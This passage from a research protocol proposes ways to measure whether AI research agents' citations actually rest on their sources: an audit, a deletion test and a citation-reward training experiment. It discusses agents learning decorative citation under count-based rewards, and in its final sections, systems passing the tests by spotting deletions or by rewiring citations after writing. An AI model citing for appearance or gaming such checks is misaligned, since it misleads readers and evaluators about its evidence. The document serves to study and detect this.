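3. Split the answers into single factual statements, list the claim–citation pairs and draw a random sample of pairs from each answer.
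4. Remove model names and convert all citations to one format, so that raters can't tell which model wrote an answer.
5. Have two raters independently read the whole saved source for each pair and apply the coding table, including severity. A third person settles disagreements.
6. In the same answers, count the claims that needed a citation but have none.

Raters should note a second error if they find one. Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.15 errors per wrong quotation in the five medical studies that reported the number.

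Raters also need to judge the exact wording of the claim, because a source may support only a weaker version of it. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took claims that matched a passage and paired each with a version that was slightly too strong, for example in scope or certainty. When told only to check for support, four AI judges failed to score the accurate version higher in 47.2% of pairs. Telling them to consider the strength of the evidence reduced this to 24.5%. An LLM judge can extend the audit to more citations, but people still have to grade a sample from each agent to correct for the judge's errors.

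The evaluator should report errors both per citation and per claim, because deleting bad citations improves only the per-citation figure. The separate count of uncited claims helps reveal such deletions, since it rises whenever a claim loses its only citation.

### How many pairs to grade

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

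independent pairs. For an error rate of 17%, close to the medical average, and a margin of 3 percentage points, *n* is about 600.

Pairs from the same answer are not independent, because an agent that misreads one page may cite it several times. If each answer contributes *m* pairs and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the evaluator has to multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With ten pairs per answer and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the audit needs about 1,140 pairs from 114 answers. Grading only three pairs per answer lowers the factor to 1.2, so about 720 pairs from 240 answers give the same precision. This is usually less work, since collecting more answers takes less time than grading hundreds more pairs. If some answers have many more citations than others, the evaluator should weight the results so that pairs from long answers are not underrepresented.

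The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption to check in a pilot study. If it were 0.3, the audit would need about 2,230 pairs if each answer supplied ten, or 960 if each supplied three. Khan and Bhuyan calculate confidence intervals without assuming a correlation. They resample whole questions with replacement 2,000 times, recalculate the result each time and take the middle 95% of the results.

Comparing two agents takes more pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 17% and 12%, an evaluator needs about 930 pairs from each agent, assuming three pairs per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same answer.

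### The deletion test

A citation is decorative if it would appear whether or not the source supported the claim. The deletion test checks this by giving an agent the same source with and without the supporting passage. It measures

support sensitivity = P(agent cites the source for the claim, with the passage) − P(agent cites the source for the claim, without the passage).

A value near zero is a sign of decoration, but only if the agent cites the source often in both cases.

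Wallat and colleagues stated a similar condition for faithful citations but did not test it. The proposed test has five steps:

1. Choose a pair that the raters coded as supported.
2. Find every passage in the source that supports the claim.
3. Delete those passages, and keep the title, the headings and the rest of the text.
4. Give the agent the same question and saved sources again, in some runs with the edited source and in others with the original.
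5. Record whether each new answer makes the claim and which source it cites for it.

The edited source stays on the topic, so an agent that chooses sources by topic has no reason to stop citing it.

Finding every supporting passage is the most delicate step. Hirsch and colleagues had a language model copy out supporting passages word for word, and rejected any that did not match the document exactly. An evaluator could do this with several models and have a person check both the results and any tables, captions and summaries.

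### A worked example

Suppose an agent reports that swift numbers in a county fell by 40%, and correctly cites a survey called "Breeding birds of the county, 1995–2020". The evaluator deletes the sentence with this figure and a table of yearly counts from which a reader could calculate it. The survey still describes where swifts nest and how volunteers counted them. The evaluator then runs the agent 20 times with each version of the survey. These results are invented:

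| What the answer does | Original survey | Unrelated passage deleted | Supporting passages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim and cites the survey | 18 | 17 | 8 |
| Makes the claim and cites another source | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes the claim without a citation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Does not make the claim | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Support sensitivity is 90% − 40%, or 50 points.

The runs with the original survey are the control. The evaluator chose this pair because the agent had cited the survey, so the citation rate in the original answer is 100% by selection. But the agent doesn't cite the survey every time, even when nothing has changed. Comparing the 40% with the original answer would give a sensitivity of 60 points, 10 of which would be chance variation between runs. Such variation can be large. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice with search tools on 300 questions, and its final answers differed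 on 29.3% of them.

When 100 queries were sent to Google twice, an average of 7.67 of the top ten results matched if the searches were close together, and 6.01 if they were a week apart. Because results change between searches, the evaluator should replay saved sources. The agent can still search if the evaluator gives it a search tool that covers only the saved pages.

The middle column shows the effect of editing itself. Deleting an unrelated passage of similar length lowered the citation rate by only 5 points, so most of the 50-point drop came from losing the evidence.

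Without the evidence, the agent still made the claim in 12 of the 20 runs, and it cited the survey in 8 of those 12. It dropped the claim in the remaining 8 runs, which raised its support sensitivity even though those runs contained no unsupported claim to cite. An evaluator should therefore also report the citation rate among answers that still make the claim. In this example, that rate fell only from 95% to 67%, so the agent usually cited the survey even when it made the claim without evidence.

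With twenty runs on one pair, the sensitivity estimate has a margin of error of about 25 points. Testing 200 pairs from different answers once per version would reduce this to about 8 points if the rates were similar. Repeating the runs for some pairs would show whether an average of 50 points comes from moderate sensitivity in every pair or from full sensitivity in half and none in the rest.

Choosing only supported pairs leaves out the citations most likely to be decorative. For a citation that failed the audit, the evaluator can instead add a supporting passage to the source. If the agent cites the source equally often with and without that passage, the agent's sensitivity for that pair is also zero.

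### Published tests that come close

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the sentences a model had cited for its verdict on a claim, then asked for a new verdict from the remaining text. Their "immediate sensitivity" is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses after the first deletion. On claims about Wikipedia articles, four general-purpose models scored between 44% and 75%, so they often kept a verdict without the evidence they had cited for it.

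However, a model may keep its verdict because the remaining text still supports it. Llama 3.1, which had the lowest score, initially cited only 69% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so some support often remained. The proposed test deletes all the evidence, whether or not the model cited it. It also measures whether the model keeps its citation, while immediate sensitivity measures whether it keeps its verdict.

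*EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) pairs each of 40 questions with four sets of documents, including one with the evidence removed. Given a plain prompt, all three models declined every question in that set. But the remaining passages were about other subjects, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird* for a question about an earthquake in Sichuan, which made the missing evidence easy to notice. When a different prompt told one model to classify the evidence first, the model correctly declined only 8 of the 40 questions. In most of the other cases, it wrongly reported a conflict between sources and did not answer. A single pass-or-fail score would not distinguish this mistake from answering from memory, so the deletion test records each outcome separately.

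*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) includes a control for the disruption caused by editing. The agent in the study explored a network of linked facts and cited some of its entries. Removing the cited entries lowered the agent's accuracy on 25 questions from 76% to 36%, while removing the same amount of other material at random resulted in 84% accuracy. Yet even the random removals changed 31% of the answers, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the agent relied on what was removed.

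In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed whole documents one at a time and compared each removal's effect with whether the model had cited that document. This method can reveal influential documents that the model didn't cite, but it can't measure support sensitivity because a model can't properly cite a removed document.

Removing evidence also doesn't show whether the model could answer from memory. *RAG-Stress* (2026) therefore first asks each question without documents. Adding this step to the deletion test would let an evaluator report separate results for claims the model can produce from memory.

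### The reward experiment

The audit and the deletion test describe what an agent does now. To find out whether a reward can teach decorative citation, an experimenter has to change the reward and keep everything else the same. The proposal is to train copies of one model, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same questions, search tools and number of steps. All copies earn the same reward for a good answer, and differ only in the reward for citations:

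| Copy | Reward for citations |
|---|---|
| Count | A fixed amount for each different source cited, whether or not it supports the claim |
| Support | A gain for each citation that supports its claim, a loss for each one that does not, and nothing for a missing citation |
| Ignore | None |

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used a reward much like the one for the support copy. A statement containing a correct answer earned 0.5 points, and its citation added another 0.5 if correct or subtracted 0.5 if not. Zhu and colleagues' formula would be less suitable because it never scores a citation that doesn't support its statement lower than a missing citation.

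The support reward should also count only claims that bear on the question. Otherwise, the agent could increase its reward by adding well-sourced trivia. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses a similar problem by rewarding agents for connected evidence as well as factual grounding.

The count reward needs a high cap. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, so a reward provides no training signal when every answer earns it in full. Shao and colleagues' format reward reached its maximum early in training and contributed little after that. The same would probably happen with long reports if the count reward were capped at six sources.

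After training, the experimenter audits all the copies and runs the deletion test on them. The main result is

effect of counting = support sensitivity of the count copy − support sensitivity of the ignore copy.

Suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 60 points, the ignore copy 55 and the count copy 30. The effect of counting is then 30 − 55 = −25 points. Comparing the count copy with the original model would give −30, but 5 of those points came from other aspects of training.

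The count copy will probably retrieve more pages and write longer answers, which could overload it and cause errors. All copies should therefore receive the same saved sources in the deletion test. The experimenter should also report what share of questions each copy answers. One model in Sim and colleagues' study answered between 1% and 4% of questions before training and all of them afterwards, and a change that large could alter which claims enter the comparison.

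Each reward needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. With only one run, the experimenter can't tell an effect of the reward from ordinary variation between runs, even if the raters grade many citations.

Shao and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, which compared DR Tulu with and without its citation reward. Both versions could still earn the format reward for citing anything, so neither was a true ignore copy. The experiment also had no count copy or deletion test.

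If rewarding the model for the number of citations made them much less faithful, that would show that such a reward can cause decorative citation in that model. It would not show that commercial agents learned to cite decoratively this way, because their developers may use different rewards. Training another copy of the model with a reward model built from real users' votes would come closer to testing that.

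### A cheaper version that varies the prompt

An evaluator who can't train models can keep the model fixed and vary the prompt. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* did this for references that models wrote from memory. Its four prompts would also work with the deletion test if the prompt that permits uncertainty also let the model leave claims uncited.

Suppose a model's support sensitivity is 30 points when the prompt requires a citation after every sentence and 75 points when the prompt allows uncited claims. The model can then often withhold a citation when the evidence is missing, but requiring one after every sentence makes it do so less often. This result would be useful to developers because their instructions to an agent may include the same requirement.

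This result would not show how the model came to behave this way. A model that had learned to follow instructions closely, but was never rewarded for looking well sourced, could respond the same way. Low sensitivity with every prompt might come from a strong habit of decorative citing or from an inability to recognize missing evidence. To check for that inability, the evaluator can show the model the claim and the edited source in a separate run and ask whether the source supports the claim. If the model correctly answers no but still cites the source when writing, inability probably doesn't explain the low sensitivity.

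### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Audit | Deletion test | Reward experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Wrong details and mixed-up sources; some citations missing where the agent had good evidence | High sensitivity, whatever the number of sources | The count copy cites more, but its sensitivity matches the ignore copy's |
| Overload | More errors when the agent retrieves more pages | High sensitivity with a few sources, falling as the evaluator adds more | The copies have similar sensitivity when given the same sources |
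| Post-rationalization | Few errors on familiar facts, more on recently changed ones | The claim often survives the deletion; the citation disappears if the agent checks for support and stays if it only matches words | The support copy has higher sensitivity, but its claims survive deletion as often as before |
| Learned decoration | Many unrelated or unsupportive sources, padding and few uncited claims | Low sensitivity even with a few sources, and high citation rates both with and without the passage | The count copy has lower sensitivity than the ignore copy |

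The audit column alone can't show whether an agent is overloaded or cites by topic. Onweller and colleagues found that support fell with more tool calls. This fits overload, but an agent that cites by topic would also make more errors if longer searches led it to write more claims from memory. The deletion test can distinguish the two if the agent receives the edited source with 2, 10 or 50 other saved pages. If sensitivity is high with 2 pages and low with 50, overload is the better explanation.

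Learned decoration and careless post-rationalization both predict low sensitivity, and only the reward experiment separates them. Even that experiment may not fully separate them, because a count reward might work by making post-rationalization more common. An agent may also have several of these problems at once. The evaluator should then compare how much each intervention changes the results instead of looking for a single cause.

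### How a system could pass without using its sources

Developers could train models directly on the deletion test. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on texts with and without the evidence, teaching it to withhold a verdict when the evidence was missing. The model's immediate sensitivity on Wikipedia claims rose from 44% to 99%. Ordinary training on the same kind of claims, without deletions, lowered it to 11%.

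A high score after such training may reflect a real improvement, since the trained model also scored between 92% and 96% on three other sets of claims it had not trained on. But all the tests removed evidence in the same way, so the model could have learned to notice signs of a deletion. An evaluator can check this by replacing the evidence with neutral text in some trials, or by using pairs of real pages on the same topic where only one contains the fact. The evaluator can also delete an unrelated passage, because a model that reacts to gaps would stop citing sources then too.

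The training may have made the model less accurate on claims about the climate, where its accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training. On the Wikipedia claims, the difference was under one point.

A system can also pass both the audit and the deletion test by correcting its citations after writing. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker that does this. In one example, a sentence said that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage said only that a type of model is trained on potentially sensitive data. The checker found a passage that supported the sentence and changed the citation to point to it, leaving the sentence as it was. When it finds no supporting passage, it marks the citation as unverified.

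These citations depend on support, so they are not decorative, but the passage the checker chose may not have influenced the sentence. High support sensitivity is therefore evidence against decoration, but it does not prove use. To test use, the evaluator has to see whether the claim itself changes when the evidence changes, and memory and duplicate sources make that difficult.

An agent could also improve its audit results by adding easy, well-sourced claims, such as that swifts are birds. Raters can limit this by marking which claims help answer the question and reporting a separate error rate for those.

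The test makes the opposite mistake when the evaluator overlooks some of the evidence while editing the source. If the yearly counts had stayed in the swift survey, an agent could have calculated the 40% from them and cited the survey correctly, but the test would have counted the citation as decorative. Deng and colleagues point out that annotators usually mark only enough evidence to settle a claim. Before the test is run, someone who has not seen the original source should therefore read the edited one and check that it no longer supports the claim.

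### What the protocol would cost

Raters' time accounts for most of the audit's cost. If each rater needs ten minutes per pair, two raters would spend a combined total of about 240 hours on 720 pairs, or 380 hours on 1,140. Generating the answers costs much less. Shao and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that answering a scientific question cost $1.80 with OpenAI's deep research agent and about a fifth of a cent with DR Tulu. At those prices, 240 answers would cost about $430 with OpenAI's agent or 50 cents with DR Tulu.

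The deletion test needs less human work. People have to prepare and check the edited sources, which would take about 50 hours for 200 pairs at 15 minutes each. A program can then read the citations in each answer, and the evaluator already knows which version of the source lacks the evidence, so someone only has to judge whether the new answer makes the same claim. Testing 200 pairs with three versions of each source takes 600 runs, or three per pair. Faizan and Alharthi's method takes about 11 runs per question, and they switched off the removal step when they evaluated all 7,405 of their questions.

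Access is a bigger obstacle than price. Outsiders usually can't substitute edited pages for the live ones that a finished product fetches. An evaluator can run the underlying model in a separate agent, as Onweller and colleagues did, but the results may not apply to the product. Developers could run the test on their own products much more easily.

The reward experiment needs the most computing because it requires nine training runs, three for each of three rewards, with a different seed each time. Shao and colleagues wrote that testing every combination of their additional rewards was beyond their computing budget. Sim and colleagues kept their training smaller by using models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, a fixed set of documents for each question, and 300 questions in one stage and 3,000 in the next. A first version of the experiment could do the same, though its results might not hold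 for larger agents that search for themselves.

Auditing all nine copies by hand at 930 pairs each would take about 2,800 hours. The experimenter could instead run the deletion test on every copy, use an LLM judge for the audit, and have people grade 200 pairs per copy to correct the judge. The grading would take about 600 hours.
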